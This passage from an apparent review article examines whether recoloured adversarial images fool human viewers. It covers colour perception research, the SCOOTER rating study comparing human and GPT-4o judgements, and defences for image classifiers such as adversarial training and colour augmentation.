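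Because people compared the images directly, this threshold applies to the strictest sense of "hard to perceive", in which a change is too small to detect. Most recolouring attacks exceed it. ColorFool's shifts for unrestricted regions average about 98 units before scaling, if a and b are combined into one distance. With a maximum of 1,000 trials, the typical scaled shift would pass the threshold of 2.2 units at about trial 23. PerC-AL's typical differences per pixel, 0.2 to 0.4 units, are well below the threshold, but they are measured with CIEDE2000, which gives different values from ordinary Lab distance.

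People can fail to notice a visible colour change. Foster and Reeves point out that when the light changes over minutes or hours, people generally need larger colour differences to notice a change, because they have to compare what they see with colours they remember. They also acknowledge that differences that are obvious in laboratory images may be less obvious in the real world.

### Fine colour noise and broad patches

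The eye blends fine patterns of colour more readily than fine patterns of light and dark. If it averaged colour over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, the coin-toss noise in the earlier example would typically change a block's average b by only 6/5, or 1.2 units, while the uniform shift would still change it by 6. The eye's coarse colour resolution can therefore hide the pixel-by-pixel noise of the PerC attacks, but not a recoloured curtain.

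People are very sensitive to broad patterns of colour. *Sensory and cognitive contributions of color to the recognition of natural scenes* (Gegenfurtner and Rieger, 2000) cites measurements showing that people can detect coarse colour patterns at much lower contrast than patterns of light and dark. Contrast here is measured in the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to colour.

Although the eye is more sensitive to colour contrast than to light-dark contrast, people detect ordinary colour photographs no more easily than black-and-white ones. Gegenfurtner and Rieger showed 33 people photographs for 64 milliseconds in the top or bottom half of a screen, then covered the whole screen with a mask and asked where the photograph had been. People could tell once the photograph had about a tenth of its original contrast, whether it was in colour or not. The researchers explain that colour contrast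 in their photographs was 20 to 25 times lower than light-dark contrast, which more than cancels the eye's greater sensitivity to colour. An attack that replaces muted colours with vivid ones raises the colour contrast, so its changes may be easier to see than the natural colours they replace.

### Colour constancy

Colour constancy is the ability to see a surface as having the same colour under different lights. A white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish lamp, although the light reaching the eye differs. Foster and Reeves give a typical level of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no constancy) to 1 (perfect), based on more than 60 measurements from different laboratories.

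If an attack gives a whole photograph a mild yellow tint, viewers may attribute it to the lighting and see nothing odd. Colour constancy can therefore help the image look natural, but the change is still above the detection threshold, because people can see the tint when they compare the image with the original.

However, some changes to a whole picture do not resemble a change in lighting. New lighting multiplies the signals in each type of cone by roughly the same factor for all surfaces, so the ratios between surfaces stay nearly constant. In the following example, which uses RGB values as rough substitutes for cone signals, warmer light raises red by 10% and lowers blue by 20%.

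| Surface | Original | Warmer light | Hue shift of 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wall | (130, 130, 130) | (143, 130, 104) | (130, 130, 130) |
| Orange-brown door | (200, 100, 50) | (220, 100, 40) | (50, 200, 100) |
| Door's red divided by wall's red | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

The hue-shift attack applies the same rule to every pixel, but it can turn a door green and leave a grey wall unchanged. No ordinary change in lighting would do this, so colour constancy does little to hide the attack in a picture with both grey and colourful surfaces.

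A uniform shift in Lab is closer to a change in lighting, but not identical. If the bluish part of the light increases by 20%, the b value falls by about 13 for a white surface, 7 for a mid-grey one and 4 for a dark grey one with a lightness of 20. An attack that lowers b by 7 everywhere therefore tints the shadows too strongly and the highlights too weakly. Viewers may not mind, but nobody seems to have tested this.

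Constancy can also fail when the light actually changes. Foster and Reeves predicted how often this happens, using 50 images of outdoor scenes in Portugal that recorded the spectrum of the light reflected at each point. They simulated changes between average daylight and either a setting sun or a northern sky, and assumed that the viewer's eyes had fully adapted to each light. They found that the apparent colour would change noticeably over at least 5% of the area in 60% of the scenes, and at least 10% of the area in 44%. These figures use a newer colour space than Lab, but Lab gave slightly higher ones, 68% and 54%. No one looked at the scenes under the different lights to test the predictions.

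Colourful surfaces caused most of the failures. In a garden scene, about half of the sampled points changed noticeably, and purple flowers changed most. In a scene of mostly green leaves, only 1% of points did. The median correlation between the size of the change and a surface's chroma was 0.65, compared with 0.09 for its lightness. Pictures with muted colours may therefore be easier to tint without people noticing.

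The results also depend on the assumption that viewers adapt fully. With a standard allowance for incomplete adaptation, the share of scenes in which at least 10% of the area changed noticeably rose from 44% to 90%. A photograph on a screen fills only part of the view, so the viewer's eyes probably stay partly adapted to the room. That would make tints in photographs harder to discount than the same tints in real lighting.

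Colour constancy does even less to hide an attack that turns one wall purple and leaves the rest of the room unchanged. Foster and Reeves argue that people can attribute a colour change to the light only if the change doesn't coincide with the edges of an object. When it does, it looks like a change in the object itself and can attract attention automatically. Uluru in Australia, for example, seems to turn from orange to purplish-brown at sunset, although only the light is changing.

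In another experiment, Foster and Reeves showed people chequerboards of coloured surfaces under a simulated change in lighting, alongside a corrected version that kept the ratios between the surfaces exactly constant. People tended to judge the corrected version more natural, even though the uncorrected one was physically accurate. The more the ratios changed in the uncorrected version, the more often people favoured the corrected one. An attack that changes different surfaces in different ways disturbs these ratios.

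A purple wall can still look natural because people paint walls purple. The viewer accepts that the wall is an unusual colour, and colour constancy plays no part. Neither colour constancy nor a plausible explanation for the colour would make a purple dog look natural.

### Colours away from the point of gaze

People feel that they see colour across their whole field of view. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested this by removing colour from the outer part of people's view. The 160 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes and played 360-degree films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal. Their only task was to look around naturally.

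Each person watched four ordinary 20-second films, then a fifth that stayed in full colour for 7 seconds. Over the next 5 seconds, the fifth film lost its colour everywhere except in a circle around the point the person was looking at. The circle moved with the person's gaze for the remaining 8 seconds. Within it, colour was complete up to 4° from the centre, then faded towards the edge.

The experimenter then asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had noticed anything different about the colours. The table counts only people who answered no to all four and confirmed, after seeing the effect with an explanation, that they had missed it. Forty people saw each size of circle.

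| Radius of the coloured circle | Share who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° is about 20 cm across at arm's length and covers less than 5% of the visual field. Almost a third of the people who saw this version did not notice that everything outside the circle was grey.

Every participant could see the grey area when the experimenter pointed it out, so the change was visible even to those who had not noticed it. Cohen and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, which people usually direct to where they are looking or are about to look. In a second experiment, 20 of the participants watched for the loss of colour and pressed a button when they saw it. They detected it half the time when it began about 37.5° from the point of gaze. In the first experiment, only 17% had noticed it at 32.5°, even though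 the grey lasted much longer.

These results apply better to someone walking through a room than to someone looking at a photograph. A photograph 20 cm wide, seen from 60 cm away, extends only 9.5° to either side of its centre, so a person looking at the middle would have the whole picture within the smallest circle in the experiment. If they looked at one edge, the other would be about 18° away, where half of the participants missed a loss of colour, but people usually move their eyes around a picture. Weak awareness of peripheral colour is therefore unlikely to hide a recolouring for long, except on a very large display.

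Cohen and colleagues removed colour instead of changing it, and left open whether people would also miss reversed colours. *How Much Color Do We Really See?* (Neuroskeptic, 2020) reports on another study, by Cohen and Jordan Rubenstein, in which most people did not notice massive colour distortion in their peripheral vision.

People can see some colour information even far from where they are looking. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, showed 21 students a ring of 24 coloured letters for 300 milliseconds, about 21° from where they were looking. The students' main task was to recall a letter from one quarter of the ring, but they also judged whether the colours had been similar or varied. They were right 74.4% of the time about the quarter they had attended to and 66.3% of the time about the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. An attack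 that fills the edge of a view with many new colours might therefore be more noticeable than one that replaces a few colours with a few others.

People may also notice colour changes more easily in places they know. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) links awareness of peripheral colour to memory of the scene. If the link holds for photographs, someone who has lived in a room may notice its recoloured walls sooner than a stranger would.

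### Missing a change between two views

A sudden change normally produces a visible flicker that draws attention to it. A blank screen or an eye movement at the same moment can mask the flicker, and people then have to compare what they see with what they remember. They often miss even large changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

Le Moan and Pedersen (2019), in *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, tested how well people notice colour changes. They prepared 100 cartoon scenes, each in two versions that differed only in the colour of one object. The two versions alternated on a screen, each appearing for 800 milliseconds and separated by an 80-millisecond interruption, until the participant clicked on the difference or 60 seconds had passed. The 66 participants, who lived in New Zealand and Norway, saw 61 pairs each on average and knew that each pair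 contained exactly one difference.

The colour changes ranged from 1.2 to 22.3 units, with a median of 5.3, in a relative of Lab in which one unit is roughly the smallest visible difference. All of them were large enough to see in principle. Le Moan and Pedersen calculated the most typical detection time for each pair and found two separate groups, one below and one above about 36 seconds, so people typically needed more than half a minute to find the change in the harder pairs, even though they knew it was there.

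Some people were also consistently faster than others at finding the changes. The researchers divided the 60 participants who passed their quality checks into a faster group of 20 (average age 29.1) and a slower group of 40 (average age 38.6). A test with young volunteers might therefore overestimate how quickly the general public would find a change.

People can miss a change that is slow enough, even when nothing interrupts their view. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, showed each of 923 people one 20-second cartoon video. A large central object or surface, such as a car or a wall, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. Each video also contained one to three quick changes, such as a rocket tilting the other way. People were asked to look for changes but were not told what kind.

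People reported 12% of the fades, compared with 44% of the quick changes. Almost nobody noticed yellow fading to orange, while about a quarter of people noticed blue fading to yellow. In three of the pictures, none of 50 people noticed yellow fading to orange over 16 seconds, but nearly 80% of another 32 people noticed the same change when it happened quickly, so the low rates were not due to the colours being too similar to tell apart.

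In three later tests, where each person watched several videos, people reported only 0.4%, 0.7% and 2.3% of the fades. The first two rates are probably low partly because the researchers chose pictures and colour pairs whose fades nobody had noticed before. The third test had no quick changes to distract people, and they still missed nearly all the fades.

Attention and memory may not fully explain why people miss changes. *Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) describes an experiment in which people already knew what the change was and where it was. If the change was one that usually took a long time to find, they still had to look much nearer to its location to see it. Neighbouring shapes interfere with one another away from the point of gaze, so people looking for a difficult change have to move their eyes until they land near it. A recoloured object in a cluttered picture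 may be hard to find for the same reason.

In all these experiments, the original colour was on the screen at some point, but someone who comes across a recoloured photograph online usually sees only the altered version. Change blindness does not apply in that case, because the viewer has no earlier version to compare the photograph with. Whether the viewer suspects anything depends on whether the colours look natural.

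Change blindness matters if the viewer has seen the original, for example a friend who looked through holiday photographs before their owner altered them. Such a viewer could miss a visible change, and may be more likely to miss it when the two views are days apart rather than a fraction of a second.

It can also affect tests that show people both versions. In Bhattad and colleagues' test of cAdv, workers chose at close to chance, but they saw each pair for only three seconds. Le Moan and Pedersen's participants often needed far longer than that to find one recoloured object. cAdv can spread its changes over more of the picture, which should make them easier to find, and people don't need to find a specific difference to prefer one image. Still, some workers may have guessed because they had too little time to find the difference, not because both images looked equally natural.

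### When people use colour to recognise scenes

People can miss large changes in colour and still use colour to recognise what they are looking at. In their main experiment, Gegenfurtner and Rieger showed 20 students a photograph for 16 to 64 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random rectangles and lines. The students then saw the photograph again next to a similar one and picked the one they had seen first. The photographs showed green landscapes, flowers, rock formations and scenes with man-made objects.

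The first view could be in colour or in black and white, and so could the test. The black-and-white versions had the same luminance at every pixel, so only the colour differed. The results depended on how long the first view lasted:

- After 16 milliseconds, students recognised photographs better if they had first seen them in colour, even when the test was in black and white. They could not have done this by remembering a coloured patch. Gegenfurtner and Rieger think that colour helped them separate the picture into regions.
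- After 64 milliseconds, colour helped only when the test was in colour too. This suggests that the students now remembered the colours themselves.

So colour contributed even when people saw a picture for less than a fiftieth of a second. An attack that gives two neighbouring regions the same colour, or splits one region into two colours, might interfere with this early stage. However, the experiment did not test false colours, and the students only had to match pictures, not name the places.

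Colour also helps people remember scenes they have viewed for longer. In *The contributions of color to recognition memory for natural scenes*, Wichmann, Sharpe and Gegenfurtner (2002) found that people did 5 to 10% better with colour pictures than with black-and-white ones, however long they had looked. They link the result to what people have learned about the range of colours in natural scenes. In *Recognition Memory for Colored and Black-and-White Scenes*, Brédart, Cornet and Rakic (2014) showed people 36 scenes for one second each, then mixed them with 36 new ones. People remembered the coloured scenes better, and the advantage was similar for people with a form of colour blindness. The studies by Cohen and colleagues and by Le Moan and Pedersen included only people with normal colour vision, so they don't show which colour changes colour-blind people would miss.

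Colour is most useful for recognising a scene when it is diagnostic, meaning typical enough of a kind of place to help identify it. Oliva and Schyns (2000), in *Diagnostic colors mediate scene recognition*, used Lab to study when colour combines with brightness to let people recognise scenes at a glance. They report that diagnostic colours play a part in this. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic colours contribute to the early stages of scene categorization*, recorded electrical brain activity while people rapidly categorised scenes with typical colours. They concluded that the colours contribute early in the process, which agrees with Gegenfurtner and Rieger's results for the shortest exposures.

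*Recognising the forest, but not the trees*, by Nijboer, Kanai and colleagues, summarises earlier work as showing that colour helps people recognise natural scenes but not man-made ones. Similarly, *Colour agnosia impairs the recognition of natural but not of non-natural scenes* reports that colour agnosia, a disorder that impairs knowledge of colours, affects the recognition of places such as forests and deserts but not of built ones.

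A colour change can be "hard to perceive" in the sense that the image still looks natural, or in the sense that viewers still give it the same label. Both are less likely when a natural scene is recoloured, because viewers know which colours to expect and rely partly on them to identify the scene. Viewers can still identify a recoloured hotel room by its bed, lamp and door.

The evidence suggests attackers can recolour indoor scenes with less risk of people misidentifying them than landscapes, but researchers would need to confirm this by measuring how accurately people name attacked scenes. Most experiments on scene recognition compare naturally coloured images with greyscale ones, and people who can identify a grey desert by its shapes might still be misled by a white one.

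## SCOOTER: a test of whether people can spot recoloured images

SCOOTER (Systemizing Confusion Over Observations To Evaluate Realness), a study by Fazlija and colleagues, used images from real attacks, whereas the experiments on colour vision used photographs, films and cartoons that nobody had altered to fool a classifier. People looked at one image at a time and rated how modified it seemed. The researchers' earlier paper, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), presented a prototype and argued that few papers on unrestricted attacks test their claims on people, and that none of those tests gives statistically significant results.

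### The rating task

Fazlija and colleagues ran six experiments, one per attack, on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Three of the attacks change colours: the 2018 hue-and-saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. Participants went through four stages:

1. They looked at five images of coloured dots, four hiding a digit and one without a digit. One mistake excluded them.
2. They read an explanation of what "modified" means, then picked the modified image in each of six pairs. Two mistakes excluded them. The researchers had altered these images with an ordinary photo editor, so the pairs did not reveal the style of any attack.
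3. They rated 106 images in random order: 50 real photographs, 50 images from one attack and six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real).
4. The attention checks were three badly distorted pictures and three pictures containing a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Failing two of the six excluded a participant.

For the hue-shift experiment, the researchers invited 128 people and kept 74. Of the other 54, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems. Some of those who failed the colour test were probably careless rather than colour-blind, since many never chose the option "I don't see a digit". Across all six experiments, 346 people completed the task, giving 17,300 ratings of real photographs and 17,300 of altered images.

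The photographs came from ImageNet. The researchers kept 2,966 that showed a single kind of object and that the attacked network labelled correctly with high confidence. They also checked the photographs by hand for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. Each person received a random selection, so participants rarely saw both versions of a picture and had to judge each image on its own.

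### A definition with a margin

Fazlija and colleagues start from a photograph with one correct label, which the network gives it. An altered version counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- The label that most people would choose stays the same.
- The network no longer gives that label.
- The mean rating of the altered images differs from the mean rating of real ones by at most Δ, a tolerance that the researchers set at 0.2.

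They call the third condition Δ-imperceptibility. It puts a number on "natural-looking", so a change could be obvious beside the original and still pass.

The value of 0.2 comes from a simulation. The researchers drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants from each colour experiment and recorded how far the mean rating of real photographs moved. It moved most in the hue-shift experiment, where the subset means ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, all within 0.2 of the overall mean of 0.921.

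The margin therefore reflects how much averages vary between groups of participants, not evidence about how large a gap would matter in practice. Another margin, such as 0.5, would be just as defensible, but it would not have changed any of the results below.

### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two groups have the same mean. If they do not, the groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A designer of attacks could therefore appear to show that altered images look real by testing very few people.

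An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap between real and altered images is larger than the margin unless the data show otherwise. SCOOTER uses the two one-sided tests procedure, which checks separately whether the gap is above −0.2 and whether it is below +0.2. An attack passes only if both checks succeed at the 5% level.

Suppose the mean rating is 0.05 higher for real images than for altered ones, with a standard error of 0.05. The gap is three standard errors below the upper limit and five above the lower one, so the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, the same gap is only one standard error below the upper limit, and the attack fails. A failed equivalence test can therefore mean either that the altered images look different from real ones or that the measurement was too imprecise to tell.

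All six attacks failed the check on the upper limit, with p-values that round to 1.000. For the reason just given, failing the test does not by itself show that people can perceive the changes, although Fazlija and colleagues present the failures as statistically significant evidence that they can. Their conclusion is still sound, because a one-sided p-value that close to 1 means that the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have a p-value below 0.001. The gaps are also large enough to leave little doubt.

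### The ratings

The success rate here is the share of the 2,966 photographs that the network mislabelled after the attack. The network had labelled all of them correctly before the attack. The gap is the mean rating of real photographs minus the mean rating of altered images.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | Colour | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
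| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

The gaps for the colour attacks are 10 to 14 times the margin. The average ratings are so low that only a small minority of the images can have been convincing. If a share p of the ratings is +1 or higher, the mean is at least −2 + 3p. Therefore, at most about 10% of the ratings of Natural Color Fool's images can have been "probably real" or "definitely real", compared with at most 11% for cAdv and 31% for the hue shift.

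In the colour experiments, participants spent about six seconds on each picture and had no original to compare it with. They were less sure about the real photographs, which they rated slightly below "probably real" on average.

Of the colour attacks, the oldest and simplest, which shifts hue and saturation, was the least noticeable to participants. In their paper on cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues had dismissed such images as "easily distinguishable by human", but participants rated cAdv's images as more obviously modified. Fazlija and colleagues describe the hue-shift images as having subtle greyish colours, while cAdv adds distinct patches of colour and Natural Color Fool often tints the whole picture strongly. The comparison isn't quite even, because people rated only the images that fooled the network. There were about 420 of these for the hue shift and more than 2,700 for Natural Color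 Fool, so the two sets mostly show different photographs.

### Diffusion-based attacks

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Attacks based on these models steer this process towards a picture that the classifier mislabels. They can change shapes and textures as well as colours. Their designers hope the result will still look realistic because the model was trained on many real pictures.

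Fazlija and colleagues expected more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing, but this was only partly true. DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background, and it can leave surfaces unnaturally smooth or garble text. ACA produces an essentially new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. AdvPP sharpens edges slightly and distorts the background. Its images came closest to passing, but it fooled the network less often than any other attack.

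AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs, whose average ratings fell to 0.587 and 0.715. Participants in these two experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 to 19 in the others. The rating of a real photograph evidently depends on the altered images around it, so the gap between the ratings of real and altered images is more informative than an attack's rating alone.

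Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network doesn't correlate with how well its images pass as real. But their table suggests a trade-off, because the attacks that fooled the network most often tended to produce the most obviously modified images. The rank correlation between success rate and mean rating was about −0.83. Six attacks are too few to establish this firmly, but a seventh fits the pattern. It was a version of an attack that won a competition on unrestricted adversarial examples, and its images were made against several other networks and then transferred to this one. It succeeded on only 108 photographs, or 3.6%. Another 50 participants gave its images an average rating of −0.518 and real ones 0.487. This gap of 1.01 is the smallest of the seven, though still five times the margin.

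### Image-quality scores and human ratings

Papers on attacks more often report automatic scores than human ratings. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists four common scores. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare an altered image with its original, and the Fréchet inception distance compares a set of altered images with a set of real ones. According to the survey, such scores do not always match human perception.

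Fazlija and colleagues calculated seven measures of the second kind, which compare whole sets, and combined each attack's seven rankings into one score. The table lists the attacks from best to worst by that score. It also gives two of the seven measures, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance, for which lower is better.

| Attack | Combined score | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Altered images (approx.) | Mean human rating |
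|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 29 | 147 | 0.067 | 2,730 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 18 | 548 | 0.074 | 910 | −1.67 |
| DiffAttack | 17 | 696 | 0.408 | 1,340 | −1.39 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 16 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 420 | −1.06 |
| AdvPP | 14 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 240 | −0.52 |
| ACA | 11 | 793 | 0.235 | 1,270 | −1.16 |

The attack with the best combined score got the worst rating from people, who found it the most conspicuous. Among the attacks other than ACA, a better combined score always went with a worse rating.

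The number of images probably explains part of the mismatch. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger when one set is small, and here it falls almost steadily as the number of altered images rises. Natural Color Fool succeeded on nearly every photograph, so its set shows nearly the same objects as the real set, while AdvPP's 240 images cannot cover the roughly 1,000 ImageNet classes. The kernel distance, as usually calculated, corrects for sample size, and it ranks the hue shift and AdvPP first, as people did. But it also ranks Natural Color Fool and cAdv ahead of DiffAttack and ACA, contrary to the human ratings, so sample size does not explain the whole mismatch.

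The researchers also tested 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. They calculated how well each measure's scores matched the average ratings in ranking the images, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no correlation. TOPIQ did best overall, with a correlation of 0.46 for the hue shift but only 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv.

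These correlations understate the agreement for some attacks because the human averages are noisy. On average, about 1.7 people rated each Natural Color Fool image in the analysis, compared with nearly nine for each hue-shift image, and an average of so few ratings is hard for any measure to predict. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the best correlation was still 0.10.

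A more basic problem is that these 15 measures assess how much an image differs from its original, which the participants usually had not seen. Even an accurate measure of visible difference would not necessarily predict whether an image looks natural. Recolouring a beige wall pale green lowers PSNR although the picture may still look ordinary, while a smaller change to someone's face may immediately look wrong.

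The tests did not include NIMA, but the human ratings make Natural Color Fool's good NIMA scores look like poor evidence of natural colours.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, to rate all the real and altered images. The prompt repeated much of the explanation given to participants of what counts as modified. The last column gives the share of images that the model rated on the correct side of zero.

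| Images | Mean rating, people | Mean rating, GPT-4o | Correct side, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o ranked the colour attacks in the same order as people did and detected the great majority of their images, so it was a much better guide than the combined score. It failed on AdvPP, usually taking its images for real photographs, while people on average leaned towards "modified".

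SCOOTER recommends GPT-4o only as a first check. Rating a full set of 2,966 images with the model would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a study with 50 people. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, the designer can save the cost of the human study, but people still need to confirm a good result from the model. The figures apply to a model from 2024, and newer ones may agree with people more or less closely.

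### Which claims the results contradict

The results contradict the claim that these three colour attacks, at the settings used, produce natural-looking images. They also rule out the stronger claim that the changes are generally too small for people to detect. If people could not tell an altered image from its original side by side, they would have no reason to rate the two so differently when they saw them separately.

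SCOOTER directed participants' attention to the changes, so it did not test whether people would notice them unprompted. The recruitment notice was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. Before the task, participants were also told to count unusual or unnatural colouring as modification, though they were warned that indoor lighting can turn real photographs yellow. Someone scrolling through a friend's holiday pictures has no such instructions and may not care that a wall is an odd colour.

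Participants may also have improved with practice. Half of the pictures they rated came from a single attack, so a person who had seen ten of Natural Color Fool's red tints would know what to look for in the eleventh. Someone who comes across only one such picture cannot learn the attack's style in this way.

The tests at the start removed some of the people least able to see or understand the changes, but this probably made little difference to the averages. In the cAdv experiment, the researchers let seven people continue after they had made two mistakes in the comprehension test. Including them would have moved the average for altered images only from −1.674 to −1.650.

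SCOOTER also does not test whether recolouring preserves an image's label, although this is the first condition in the researchers' own definition of an adversarial example. Participants rated how modified an image looked but did not name what it showed. Most recoloured objects are probably still recognisable, with possible exceptions such as the green lizard that Natural Color Fool turned red. The success rates therefore measure only how often the network's answer changed, and some of the images may not be adversarial examples.

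### The attacked network and the choice of photographs

The attacked network was a ResNet-50 that its developers had adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. Fazlija and colleagues chose it because tiny changes do not easily fool it. They acknowledge that this choice may have forced the attacks to use stronger colours, and that the example images in the original papers look less extreme. Choosing photographs that the network classified with high confidence probably also forced the attacks to use stronger colours.

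How much this matters should depend on the attack. The hue shift widens its saturation range after every failed trial, so a resistant network leads to stronger changes. cAdv also keeps adjusting its colour hints until the network misclassifies the image. Natural Color Fool, by contrast, always runs its full search and keeps the colours that mislead the network most, even when milder ones would work. Its images would probably look almost as strongly coloured if it attacked an ordinary network.

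The high-confidence photographs may also explain why the hue shift succeeded so rarely. Hsiung and colleagues' much shorter hue search made an adversarially trained ResNet-50 mislabel about 39% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures it had labelled correctly, compared with 14.2% in SCOOTER. Four networks without adversarial training, including a standard ResNet-50, correctly labelled between 93% and 96% of the images that did fool the attacked network. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training can make a network more sensitive to hue.

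Different settings may explain why cAdv did so much worse here than in its designers' own test. The designers used the variant that stays closest to the original colours, while Fazlija and colleagues let the attack modify four of the eight segments, apparently a freer setting. The two tests also used different questions.

The study did not include ColorFool, ReColorAdv or AdvCF. ColorFool is the most important omission because its semantic limits might have made its images look more natural than those of Natural Color Fool, although ColorFool came last in Zhao and colleagues' user study.

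The study also did not use scene photographs. ImageNet pictures usually centre on one object, often an animal whose colours people know well. The walls, curtains and bedding in a bedroom could plausibly be almost any colour, so people might be less likely to notice recolouring there, but a purple beach would probably be at least as easy to spot as a red lizard. ImageNet's old, poorly lit photographs could also have helped the attacks, because they made participants less certain about the real images.

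The participants' median age was 29, and South Africans were the largest national group. The researchers asked people to set their screens to full brightness and switch off colour filters, but could not check whether they did. Differences in screen settings add noise to the ratings, but are unlikely to account for gaps of two points or more on a scale that spans only four points.

### Later human studies

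No independent group seems to have repeated the colour experiments. Three later studies of other attacks show how much such results depend on the images and the question asked.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffAttack again, this time with images made to fool ordinary networks. Eight people looked at one image at a time and answered "original" or "modified". They judged 91.5% of clean images original, and 57.0% of DiffAttack's. In SCOOTER, DiffAttack's images had an average rating of −1.386, so at most 31% of their ratings can have been "unsure" or better. Because ordinary networks are easier to fool, DiffAttack may have been able to make less visible changes, which would support the worry about SCOOTER's adversarially trained network.

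However, the two studies differ in other ways. Shaar and colleagues mixed DiffAttack's images with those of three other attacks. People recognised the other attacks' images as modified more than 80% of the time, so DiffAttack's may have seemed more natural by comparison. Shaar and colleagues call their small study only a directional signal. Even so, DiffAttack's images were far from passing as clean ones.

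*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a norm-bounded attack on models that process both images and text. Participants sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images when the limit on changes was 16 levels out of 255, and 27.4% when it was 8. The share of clean images wrongly called perturbed also rose at the lower limit, and the detection figures are hard to interpret without it. They still suggest that some attacks can escape notice even when people are looking for them. This result does not carry over to the colour changes in SCOOTER, which were much larger than 16 levels in many places.

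*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) showed 121 people images of traffic signs and asked whether each was likely to appear in daily life, a question worded so as not to prompt them to look for an attack. It also checked what people took the signs to be, which SCOOTER did not. A similar study of recoloured scenes could first ask people to name the place, to test whether the original label still fits, and only then ask whether anything about the picture had struck them as odd, to test whether they had noticed the change.

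## Training and certifying classifiers against colour changes

People usually spot recoloured images when they look for them, but many classifiers label pictures that nobody checks. JPEG compression and similar filters leave most recolourings intact, so the network itself has to handle changed colours. Researchers have tried to make networks do this through training and design, and to prove that certain colour changes cannot alter a label.

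### Why training on small pixel changes is not enough

For each training picture x with label y, adversarial training searches for the altered picture x′ on which the network does worst. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to do better on x′:

minimise over θ the average of: max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

L is the loss, which is high when the network f gives the correct label a low probability. The distance d and the limit ε determine which changes the network learns to resist. If ε is 8 levels out of 255, the search excludes a hue shift that changes a pixel's red value by 150.

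For example, the colour-averaging classifier from the first section gave one indoor picture a score of 1.8. If an attack may change each a and b value by at most 1 unit, the score can fall by at most 0.7, so the search finds no wrong label to correct. But shifting b by 6 units across the whole picture still changes the label to "outdoor".

Raising the limit on pixel changes doesn't work either. With a limit of 128 levels, an attack could turn every picture into the same plain grey, which no classifier could label. Laidlaw and colleagues found that pixel distances differ greatly between attacks that people find about equally visible. They conclude that a pixel limit wide enough to cover all these attacks would ruin the network's performance.

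Adversarial training on pixel changes can help against small colour changes. In tests on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 0.4% to 54.5% under ReColorAdv, an attack that limits how far each colour moves. But in the ImageNet test by Hsiung and colleagues, it made networks more vulnerable to unlimited hue shifts. A network trained with a faster version of the same defence did worst, losing 49.3% of its correct labels, compared with 34.3% for an ordinary network.

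### Random colours during training

Colour augmentation is the simplest defence. The developer randomly changes the colours of the training pictures but keeps their labels, which makes colour a less reliable clue to what a picture shows.

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, trained networks with and without colour augmentation, then shifted the hue of the test pictures by many angles and averaged the accuracy. On 102 kinds of flower, accuracy without augmentation fell from 66.8% on unaltered pictures to 13.4% on shifted ones, but with augmentation it fell only from 68.8% to 68.4%.

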